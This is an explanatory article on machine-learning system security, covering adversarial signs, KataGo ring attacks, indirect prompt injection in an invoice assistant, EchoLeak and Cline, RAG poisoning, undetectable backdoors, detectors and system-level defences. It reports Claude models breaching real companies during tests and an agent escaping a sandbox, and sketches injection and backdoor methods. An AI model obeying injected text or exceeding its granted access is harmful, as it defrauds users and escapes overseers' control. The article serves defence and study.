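The earlier attacks were harmful in some configurations. With other settings at 35 miles per hour, one of the original attacks made the car run the sign in 20% of runs with one tracker and 50% with another. The car braked gently in both cases, and the violations disappeared when it braked harder. An unmodified existing attack on pedestrian detection, which uses a pattern printed on a T-shirt, caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs.

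Discarding detections at random also treats the misses as independent. If a real pattern hid the sign throughout one part of the approach, long runs of misses would be more common, and the car might fail more often than in the simulation.

### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's camera system in real driving conditions. Later tests on several cars suggest that such results don't carry over easily from one model to another.

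In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues, largely the same team that ran the simulation, tested four cars from recent model years. The cars gave them five pairings of car and sign type (stop signs or 25 mph limits), and they tried three published attacks on each. Because they had no access to the cars' software, they designed one version of each attack on each of two public detectors. This made 30 combinations, each run three times.

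Twenty-eight combinations failed every time, and two succeeded every time. Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car, which still read attacked speed-limit signs correctly. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other models.

One possible reason is that many cars store the signs they detect. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there. Because a single detection is enough for such a car to store a sign, an attacker has to succeed only once to make a fake sign appear, but has to hide a real one throughout the car's approach.

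Suppose the approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attack succeeds in each with probability f, independently. The probabilities that the whole attack succeeds are

hiding a real sign: fᵐ

showing a fake sign: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and faking 96.9%. If the detector's mistakes all came together, both figures would be 50%. Wang and colleagues used a version of these formulas to estimate how memory affects one published attack method. When they designed the attack with full access to the detector, it hid signs in 87.1% of frames. They estimated that it would hide a sign from a car with memory only 45.1% of the time, while the same method's fake signs would appear 87.6% of the time.

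But memory alone doesn't explain the results. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign reader, and the only car the attacks fooled had it. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones probably also mattered.

The researchers ran the tests in sunshine at 5 miles per hour and judged success by whether the car displayed the sign. The tests therefore measured the sign reader, and a driver watching the road could still have stopped.

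### A search that does not absorb the error

The Go program KataGo also has ordinary code between its network and its moves. This code runs a search like AlphaZero's, which averages the network's estimates over many positions. Wang and colleagues found a type of position where those estimates tend to err in the same direction.

Their adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is above 99%, and it often collapses only one move before the capture. More search helps, but slowly:

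| Positions searched per move | Games the adversary won | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move, even on expensive consumer hardware. The last two figures are also rough because they come from only 50 games each.

The driving software's tracker can correct an error using frames in which the detector was right, but KataGo's search gets its estimates from one network. If that network misjudges rings in general, searching more positions with rings mostly repeats the mistake. The search corrects the error reliably only when it reaches the capture itself, where the rules determine the result. People don't share this weakness. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's method from its games and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked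 KataGo program more than 90% of the time.

Blocking one attack has been much easier than fixing the underlying weakness. The team's first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a hand-written rule against early passing, that adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the protected version and discovered the attack on rings.

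KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The adversary almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the updated program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more ring positions. One new adversary won 56% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another won 91% at 512 positions with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.
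- They alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The final version usually beat all the earlier adversaries. A newly trained one beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move, with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defence.
- They replaced the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its description of the board from small neighbourhoods, and this might have made large rings hard to recognise. A program based on a transformer, a design without that restriction, lost to the same kind of attack.

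The third result makes the network's design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against an opponent that plays the same way may never reach a position that both sides misjudge. They didn't test this directly.

### When a better component makes a worse system

Correcting a model's errors can also harm the system around it. Suppose a car's distance sensor reads 10% short, so that an object 20 metres away appears to be at 18. Engineers find by testing that the car should begin braking when the reading falls to 18. If someone later corrects the sensor, the car will begin braking at a true distance of 18 metres, two metres too late, even though no component has become worse.

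*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) calls such hidden dependence *entanglement* and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs together, so changing one can alter how much weight the others should have. Adding or removing an input, or changing the training settings, has similar effects.

Engineers can fix the braking problem by retuning the planner. But Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one model can make later models in the system perform worse, even after retraining. They found this in a realistic system that uses paired cameras to detect cars and pedestrians.

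Suppose a self-driving car's classifier mislabels 10 of every 100 cyclists as pedestrians. The planner brakes for both, so these errors cause no harm. A new classifier mislabels only 4 of every 100, but it labels them as signposts, which the planner doesn't brake for. Accuracy on cyclists has risen from 90% to 96%, but the car now fails to brake for 4 of every 100 cyclists. Retraining the planner won't solve this if it receives only the label, because it would have to brake for every signpost.

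A developer who checked only the classifier's accuracy would have approved the update. Counting errors is not enough, because one wrong label may be harmless while another may cause the rest of the system to keep driving.

### Why a language model can mistake data for instructions

A driving system acts on repeated measurements, but an application built on a language model may send an email or run a command after a single output. Outsiders can often influence that output just by writing text that the model reads.

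A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents the application has fetched as one sequence of tokens. Markers can show where each part begins, but the model learns to treat the parts differently only through training. Nothing in its calculations prevents a sentence in a document from affecting the output as an instruction would. Database software can avoid a similar problem by receiving a command and its data separately, so that a customer's name is treated as data even if it looks like a command. As Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out, language models use ordinary language for data, instructions, policy and evidence.

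Suppose a company replaces its rule for paying invoices with an assistant based on a language model, which reads the invoices and can make payments. A fraudster could use prompt injection by sending an invoice with a line saying that the finance department has approved it and that the assistant should pay today. An accountant would read the line as a claim by the sender, but the assistant may follow it as if it came from the company.

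The fraudster in this example never communicates with the assistant directly. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this *indirect* prompt injection, because the instruction arrives inside content that the application reads. It differs from most jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its safety rules, because here the user is the victim. They describe the most dangerous pattern as a "confused deputy", in which the user gives the assistant authority to act and someone else's text determines how the assistant uses it.

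An assistant that stores notes between sessions could save the false approval and act on it the following week, when the original invoice is no longer in its input. In a system with several agents, one agent could also pass the instruction to another.

### Poisoned documents and poisoned training

Many applications use *retrieval-augmented generation*, which means they fetch documents to help a model answer questions. The software typically converts the question and every stored document into lists of numbers, then selects the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. The model receives these documents along with the question.

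PoisonedRAG, an attack published in 2024, plants documents in such a collection. Each planted document must resemble the target question closely enough for the software to select it, and its content must lead the model to the attacker's answer.

Suppose an application selects the five documents closest to a user's question from a collection of one million. Five planted documents make up 0.0005% of the collection, but if all five rank highest for one question, they are the only documents the model reads before answering it. Legitimate documents about other subjects don't reduce their influence, because only documents about the same subject compete for the five places.

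People use "poisoning" for attacks on training data and for attacks on documents that an application retrieves, but only the first kind changes the model's parameters. Its effects can therefore persist in other applications and in models that developers derive from the original. A poisoned document affects only applications that retrieve it, but it can work on any model they use, including one trained on clean data. It takes effect as soon as the software adds it to the collection, without any training. Deleting the document stops further harm from it unless the application has saved its content somewhere else, whereas a company that finds poisoned training data still has to repair or replace the model.

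A planted document can contain a false statement, such as a wrong dose for a medicine. It can also contain instructions for the model, which is called prompt injection. Telling the model to ignore instructions in documents might help against prompt injection, but it would not reveal that the dose was wrong.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. An attack would have had four steps:

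- An outsider sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot, worded as if for a human reader. A filter that looks for injected instructions does not recognise them.
- The employee later asks Copilot about a related subject. The retrieval software selects the email and puts it into the model's input with the company's internal documents.
- The model follows the instructions and writes confidential information from those documents into a web address in its answer.
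- The employee's browser contacts that address automatically, as browsers do to load pictures, and so delivers the information to the outsider. Copilot had protections against outside links and unapproved websites, but both had gaps.

The employee would not have had to click on anything or even open the email. Microsoft fixed the weakness before Aim Security made it public and said it had not affected any customers. EchoLeak therefore shows what an attacker could have done with a widely used product, but it is not evidence that a theft took place.

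The model's error was the third of four steps, and the harm it caused depended on the other three. If Copilot had been able to read only public documents, the same error would have revealed nothing secret. If the browser had not contacted the address, the information would have stayed on the employee's screen.

### Cline

In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of a package from the AI programming assistant Cline on npm, the main public index of JavaScript software. Like the LiteLLM attackers, this person used stolen publishing rights. Shortly before, the security researcher Adnan Khan had described how an outsider could obtain such rights by writing to a language model.

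Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort problem reports on the project's public GitHub page. Anyone could submit a report, and its title became part of the agent's input, so a title containing instructions could influence the agent. The agent had permission to run commands on the computer where it worked. That computer could not publish Cline, but it shared a store of temporary files with the publishing process, which held the passwords for releasing new versions. An attacker who controlled the agent could therefore plant files in the store and wait for the publishing process to use them.

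The agent's own permissions did not include publishing, but it could publish indirectly by changing files that another process trusted. Someone reviewing a list of those permissions might have judged the agent fairly harmless.

The unauthorised package installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the computers of people who downloaded it. OpenClaw is a real product and not a password stealer, so the incident did less damage than the attacks on LiteLLM. But the attacker chose what to install, and could have used the same access to install something much worse.

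### Tests that reached real companies

A mistake in a model's surroundings can also make its behaviour harmful. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests were supposed to take place in isolated, fictional environments, but bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that a configuration error had given the models access to the open internet.

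Security testers may ask a model to break into computers. In a sealed environment, success would have harmed nobody and given the testers useful information, but the same commands became a real break-in when they reached a real company. In the terms of Avižienis and his colleagues, the configuration error was a dormant fault until a model tried to use the connection.

The open connection made the harm possible, but how far each incident went could still depend on the model. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that three models were involved and that each behaved differently once there was evidence that its target was real.

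Such incidents were rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, that had reached a real organisation, according to figures that Willison (2026) quotes. Four of the six affected the same organisation. The review followed OpenAI's disclosure that one of its own agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. In that case there was a barrier, but the agent got through it by exploiting an unknown vulnerability.

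### What one error can cost

Anthropic's six runs were enough to affect three organisations because each could do harm without help from the others. A tracker that needs 60 straight misses works the opposite way. Repeating a task therefore makes a system safer when harm requires every attempt to go wrong, and more dangerous when one wrong attempt is enough. If a fraudster's injected instruction has a 5% chance of working on the invoice assistant, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 60 invoices succeeds is

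1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The cost also depends on what happens after an error. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 invoices a day and wrongly approves one in 1,000. A second check misses 10% of those errors, and the assistant can pay no more than €500 at a time. The average loss is at most

1,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × €500 = €50 a day

If the checker uses the same language model as the assistant, it may make many of the same errors. If the check misses 60% of the assistant's errors, the maximum average loss is €300 a day. With the original check and a payment limit of €50,000, the maximum average loss would be €5,000 a day, even though neither model had become less accurate.

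These averages describe accidental errors. A fraudster who finds wording that fools both the assistant and the checker can reuse it, and 100 invoices for €500 cost the company as much as one for €50,000.

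## Where the spread can be stopped

The company with the invoice assistant could limit its losses without changing the model, by capping payments or checking them a second time. Kawamoto and colleagues recommend such controls for every asset in a system's life cycle. A stronger version of their principle is that security is a property only of the whole system, not of the model.

### Why a good model is not enough

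No known training method produces a model that is correct on every adversarial example, and no inspection can reliably reveal certain backdoors. If both claims are true, any model a developer builds will need protection, and the developer can't confirm that a supplier's model doesn't need it. A product's safety therefore can't depend on its model alone.

Kawamoto and colleagues stated the premise about adversarial examples in January 2023, and later results have not overturned it. The best scores on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, about 75% and 77%, are far from perfect, even though the tests allowed only small changes. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on products that use machine learning, explains why the problem is hard to solve. A trained model only approximates the boundary people intend, such as the one between violent and harmless pictures, and attackers look for places where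 the two boundaries differ. Nobody can specify the intended boundary exactly, so developers have nothing to check the model against. This is a reason for pessimism, but it does not prove that a perfect method is impossible.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reach a similar conclusion from the model's lack of context. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model that refused all such requests would also have to refuse to write ordinary emails. They therefore want most defences against misuse placed where attackers try to use a model's output, such as in email scanners.

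Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to adversarial inputs such as prompt injection. But it does apply to the invoice assistant in one respect, because no amount of training would let a model work out from an invoice whether the finance department had approved it. That information is in the company's records.

### What the argument leaves out

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others in the system around it, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that work on models is useful and make exceptions for a few kinds of output, such as memorised copyrighted text.

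A stronger objection is that many of the checks developers put around a model are themselves models, and may share that model's errors. *SilentCall* (2026), a paper on backdoors in AI agents, cites experiments by Zhang and Pei in which backdoored agents leaked users' information through disguised search requests. The filtering tools NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard did not stop the leaks.

Application builders also know little about how their models were made. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a backdoor research programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public datasets and third-party models it relies on.

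Limiting what a system may do also makes it less useful. An assistant that can't make payments can't pay a fraudster, but an employee then has to pay every invoice by hand.

Fixing a weakness in a shared model can protect every product built on it. Suppose 100 products use a model with a backdoor, and 95 of their builders add a control that blocks the attack. The other five products are still exposed. If the model's developer had removed the backdoor before release, all 100 would be protected from the attack, even if their builders knew nothing about backdoors. A repair after release helps less, because existing copies and fine-tuned versions keep the old parameters until their owners replace them.

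These objections show that the system has to include the people who collected the data and trained the model, because some controls are available only to them. None of the objections shows that a model can be secure by itself.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

The best support for the premise about backdoors is mathematical. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key. With it, the firm can make a slight change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that causes the classifier to approve the loan. What the firm can hide depends on how much the bank can see:

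- If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the firm can put such a backdoor into any classifier. Without the key, the bank has no feasible way to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ.
- If the bank can also see the weights and the training data, the firm can still hide a backdoor in two simple kinds of model, one of which is a network with a single hidden layer. No efficient algorithm can tell the result from an honestly trained model.

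These proofs assume that the attacker trains the model, or at least controls the random numbers that training uses. They also assume that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as researchers believe, and that the bank has only a realistic amount of computing power.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to a class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences very much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, like pixel values. The attacker changes only how training draws the random numbers for the first layer. If the compression is strong enough, honest and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help to tell them apart.

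The harm is different, however, because the key lets its holder change an input a great deal while barely changing the output, which might help something suspicious pass for something familiar. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness in the 2022 work, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. In one of its constructions, an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so a backdoor can be undetectable and still give its owner no advantage.

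An attacker who can only plant examples in the training data has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers the rule V that decides whether an input is a trigger. The attacker supplies m examples labelled according to V, and from these the training procedure learns to apply V correctly to new inputs. A defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers about as well. If V is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either.

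Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was learnable, and did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The proof applies only if the defender already has examples of triggers, perhaps from an investigation after an attack. It covers reconstructing the trigger rule but not discovering that a backdoor exists, which Kaneko treats as a separate problem. It also excludes attackers who edit the weights or tailor the poisoned inputs to the secret rule.

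Goldwasser and colleagues suggest disrupting backdoors without finding them, by adding random noise to every input before it reaches the model. This requires a good estimate of how large the attacker's changes to the input are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes, and enough noise to mask those may also make the model useless on unaltered inputs.

### What detectors achieve in practice

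Backdoors from ordinary poisoning often leave traces. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for these backdoors without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The scanner can't feasibly try every trigger, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 125 trillion, triggers of three tokens. It narrows the search by prompting the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat. Backdoored models tend to respond by repeating fragments of their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

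The scanner then scores suspicious strings from these fragments. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much less random. An incomplete copy of the trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't need to recover it exactly.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produced the same output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. The 88% detection rate is impressive for a method that starts with no information about the trigger. The evidence on false alarms is weaker, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5.5% chance (0.8¹³) of flagging none of the 13.

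When most models are clean, even a low false-alarm rate can make most of a scanner's warnings wrong. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, and its scanner finds about 88 of those but wrongly flags 1% of the clean models. It would flag 999 clean models, so only about 8% of its warnings would be correct. The site could still use the scanner to decide which models to examine more closely, but not to delete models automatically.

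The scanner works less well when a trigger leads to varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code. It also needs the model's files, so customers who reach a model only through an online service can't use it. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a different trace. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's internal values on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts don't contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run both models on other prompts and measure how far the internal values differ:

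s(x) = the sum over all network layers of ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

A high score marks a prompt on which the suspect model does something the copy never learned. A version of this score that compares only directions was tested on a backdoor triggered by obsessive praise of Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, compared with about 4 for prompts that nearly matched the trigger. For a backdoor that requires a user both to claim a federal job and to ask about policy, the figures were only 7 and 4.

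The researchers used the same 5,180 test prompts for every model. Most came from a language model given no information about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include some. An auditor without such prompts might see nothing unusual. When the researchers tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. Their own method made those signs stronger, so an auditor might do best to use both.

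Reese and colleagues are more pessimistic about large models. In the IARPA programme, statistical analysis of the weights was fast and worked best on small models, but the signs of a backdoor became insignificant in large ones. Working backwards to find the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, though it took much more computation. They concluded that large language models make traditional methods obsolete, because these models have too many possible inputs and an abstract idea or the course of a conversation can serve as a trigger. The newer scanners avoid some of that search, but Microsoft tested its scanner on models of at most 14 billion parameters, and triggers that are fixed phrases are easier to find than those that are ideas.

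A backdoor still has to be removed after it is found, and Reese and colleagues describe complete removal without damage to normal performance as an unsolved problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a specialised form of adversarial training that improved removal in the models tested, even when the trigger was unknown. A cautious company would still replace a backdoored model if it could.

### Protecting the training data

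Developers can prevent some poisoning by recording the *provenance* of their data, meaning where each item came from and who has changed it. For example, the publisher of an image dataset that consists of web addresses can store a hash, a short code computed from a picture's contents, beside each address. If an attacker buys an expired address and puts up a different picture, the new picture's hash won't match the stored one, and the developer can discard the picture.

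The check doesn't catch pictures that were already poisoned when the publisher computed the codes. It also rejects harmless pictures that a website has resized. A record of origin can mislead when strangers contribute to a trusted site, such as in its comment section.

Filters check the content instead. Kawamoto and colleagues report that removing outliers works well against a small number of poisoned examples, which tend to look unusual. As in the factory example, an attacker may get past such a filter by using more false values and making each one less unusual.

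Even an imperfect filter can force an attacker to plant more poisoned documents. In Souly's experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. A filter that removes 60% of poisoned documents would reduce 250 to 100 and stop that attack. An attacker who knew this could plant 625 documents and still have 250 left. In general, a filter that removes a share r of the poisoned documents multiplies the number needed by 1/(1 − r), which is 2.5 for a 60% filter and 100 for a 99% filter. This assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch every poisoned document, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who finds a style the filter never flags and therefore needs no extra documents.

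Voting can give a mathematical guarantee. In Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation, the developer divides the training data into separate shares, using a fixed rule that depends only on each example's content. The developer then trains one model on each share, and the models vote on every new input.

Suppose 50 models label a message "spam" by 35 votes to 15. Each poisoned example an attacker adds affects one share and therefore one model, so it can switch at most one vote. One example can make the vote 34 to 16. Nine can only narrow it to 26 to 24, which leaves the answer unchanged, and it takes ten to reach a tie at 25 to 25. Altering an existing example can move it from one share to another, in which case it counts as two changes.

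The guarantee requires training to be repeatable, using the same random numbers each time, so that models whose data haven't changed vote as before. Its strength also varies by input. If the models vote 26 to 24 on a message, a single poisoned example can produce a tie. A guaranteed answer can still be wrong, because the guarantee covers only whether poisoning could have changed it.

Voting does not protect against some attacks. All 50 models receive the same input, so an adversarial example that fools most of them wins the vote without any poisoning. If the developer fine-tuned all 50 from the same foundation model, a backdoor in that model could control every vote, because the models share their earlier training even though their fine-tuning data is separate.

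Voting also takes more computation, since all 50 models must run for every answer, and each model is less accurate because it learns from only 2% of the data. To withstand 250 poisoned documents that each fall into a different share, a developer would need at least 501 models, even if they would all agree without the poisoning, since 500 could end in a tie. Each would train on about 0.2% of the text. That might be acceptable for a spam filter with plenty of examples, but not for a large language model, which needs vast amounts of text and gives answers that are hard to count as votes.

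### Protecting the model file

A safe file format prevents a model from running hidden code when someone loads it, but it leaves a learned backdoor intact. A *digital signature* lets users detect whether someone replaced the file on its way to them. The publisher computes a hash of the file and signs it with a private key. Users check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one parameter has changed since the publisher signed.

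A signature confirms who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the contents were sound. The publisher of a poisoned spam filter can sign it in good faith, and LiteLLM's own systems signed the malicious release of October 2026. A signature also doesn't help if users never check it or if the attacker has the private key.

*Component inventories* help after someone discovers a problem. A software bill of materials lists the packages in a product, and a similar list for models can record the foundation model, datasets and adapters behind each one. When researchers report a backdoor in a foundation model, a company with good inventories can search for every product that uses that model or one derived from it. An inventory doesn't prevent problems by itself, and it is only as complete as the information suppliers provide. It should also cover the tools used to make a product,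 such as the scanner that enabled the March attack on LiteLLM.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend signed files and inventories, loading models in isolation, and building software so that others can reproduce it exactly. They list these as types of defence and don't measure how many attacks each would stop.

None of these measures shows that the publisher trained the model honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that a firm could, in principle, prove mathematically that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data. It would also have to prove that it chose its random numbers honestly, because the hardest of their backdoors to detect can be planted by changing only those numbers. Such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and it is of little use to a customer who is paying the firm to decide how to train the model.

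### Limiting what the application can do

Controls around the model can work even if nobody has found the fault inside it. In the driving simulation, for instance, harder braking stopped the car at signs its detector recognised late.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, deals with prompt injection by separating instructions from data. Suppose an employee tells the invoice assistant to pay the latest bill from the company's printer supplier. One language model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the bill, read the amount and account number, and make the payment. Another model, which can't use any tools, extracts these two values from the bill. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and applies the company's rules before paying.

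An instruction in the bill to pay a second account has no effect on the steps, because the model that writes them never reads the bill. The separation works even if neither model recognises the instruction as an attack.

But the bill can still contain a false amount or account number, and the model that reads it will pass the false value on as data. A rule that compares the account number with the supplier's record would catch a false account number. Some tasks are also hard to separate in this way. If the employee asks the assistant to do whatever a certain email requests, the steps have to come from the email.

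A backdoor in the model that writes the program would also get past the separation. *SilentCall* describes an agent that behaves normally until the date in its system prompt falls in 2026, then sends out credentials in an extra tool call. The date is ordinary and comes from a trusted source, so cleaning the input can't remove the trigger unless the defender already knows what it is.

Restricting what the agent may do can stop the spread without that knowledge. An agent without access to credentials can't leak them, and a rule in ordinary code can block connections to unapproved addresses. Engineers call this *least authority*, which means giving each component only the permissions its task requires. They also have to count indirect permissions, such as the ability of Cline's agent to influence a release through shared files. An attacker can still misuse the authority that remains. If the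 assistant may pay known suppliers up to €500, a dishonest supplier can overcharge within that limit.

Companies can also ask a person to confirm important actions. Checking 1,000 invoices a day at 30 seconds each would take an employee more than eight hours, so the assistant would save little work. If only new accounts and payments above €500 needed approval, and there were 20 of those a day, the checks would take ten minutes. The confirmation screen should show the amount and account that the payment software is about to use. If the assistant wrote the description itself, a manipulated model could misdescribe the payment, and the employee would approve a different payment from the one described.

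A check is more useful when it relies on information the model doesn't use. *Security and Privacy* gives the example of a shop checkout that reads an item's barcode and also scans the item with a camera. A thief who puts a banana label on a bag of almonds then has to fool the camera as well. A company could similarly check invoices against its purchase orders, as long as the fraudster can't edit them.

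### Official guidance and who can follow it

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *AI 100-2 E2025*, a voluntary guide to attacks on machine learning and ways to reduce them. The guide acknowledges the limits of existing defences. For datasets collected from the web, it recommends that publishers provide hashes and that developers check them. It advises application designers to assume that prompt injection can succeed if a model reads untrusted text, and to design for this, for instance by giving separate models different permissions.

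In January 2026, Reese and colleagues recommended that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test models before using them in critical systems. They also advised combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filters during use and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough. Kawamoto and colleagues add that developers who can't trust a dataset or pre-trained model may need to treat it as poisoned even when detectors find nothing.

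Most organisations can follow only part of this advice, because each control requires access that many of them don't have.

| Control | Who can carry it out | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and records of origin | Dataset publishers, with checks by model developers | The original data |
| Filtering and voting | Model developers | The training data and control over training |
| Scanning for backdoors | Anyone who holds the model's files | The parameters and, for some methods, a clean model for comparison |
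| Safe formats and signatures | Model publishers, with checks by users | Control over the release process |
| Component inventories | Everyone who adds a component | Accurate information from their own suppliers |
| Separating instructions from data, least authority and human confirmation | Application builders and the organisations that run the applications | Control over the software around the model |

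A company that rents a model through an online service can't filter the model's training data or scan its parameters, and has to trust the provider to do so. The company can still decide what its own application may do with the model's answers. The provider can inspect the data and parameters, but it may not know that a customer has connected the model to a bank account.
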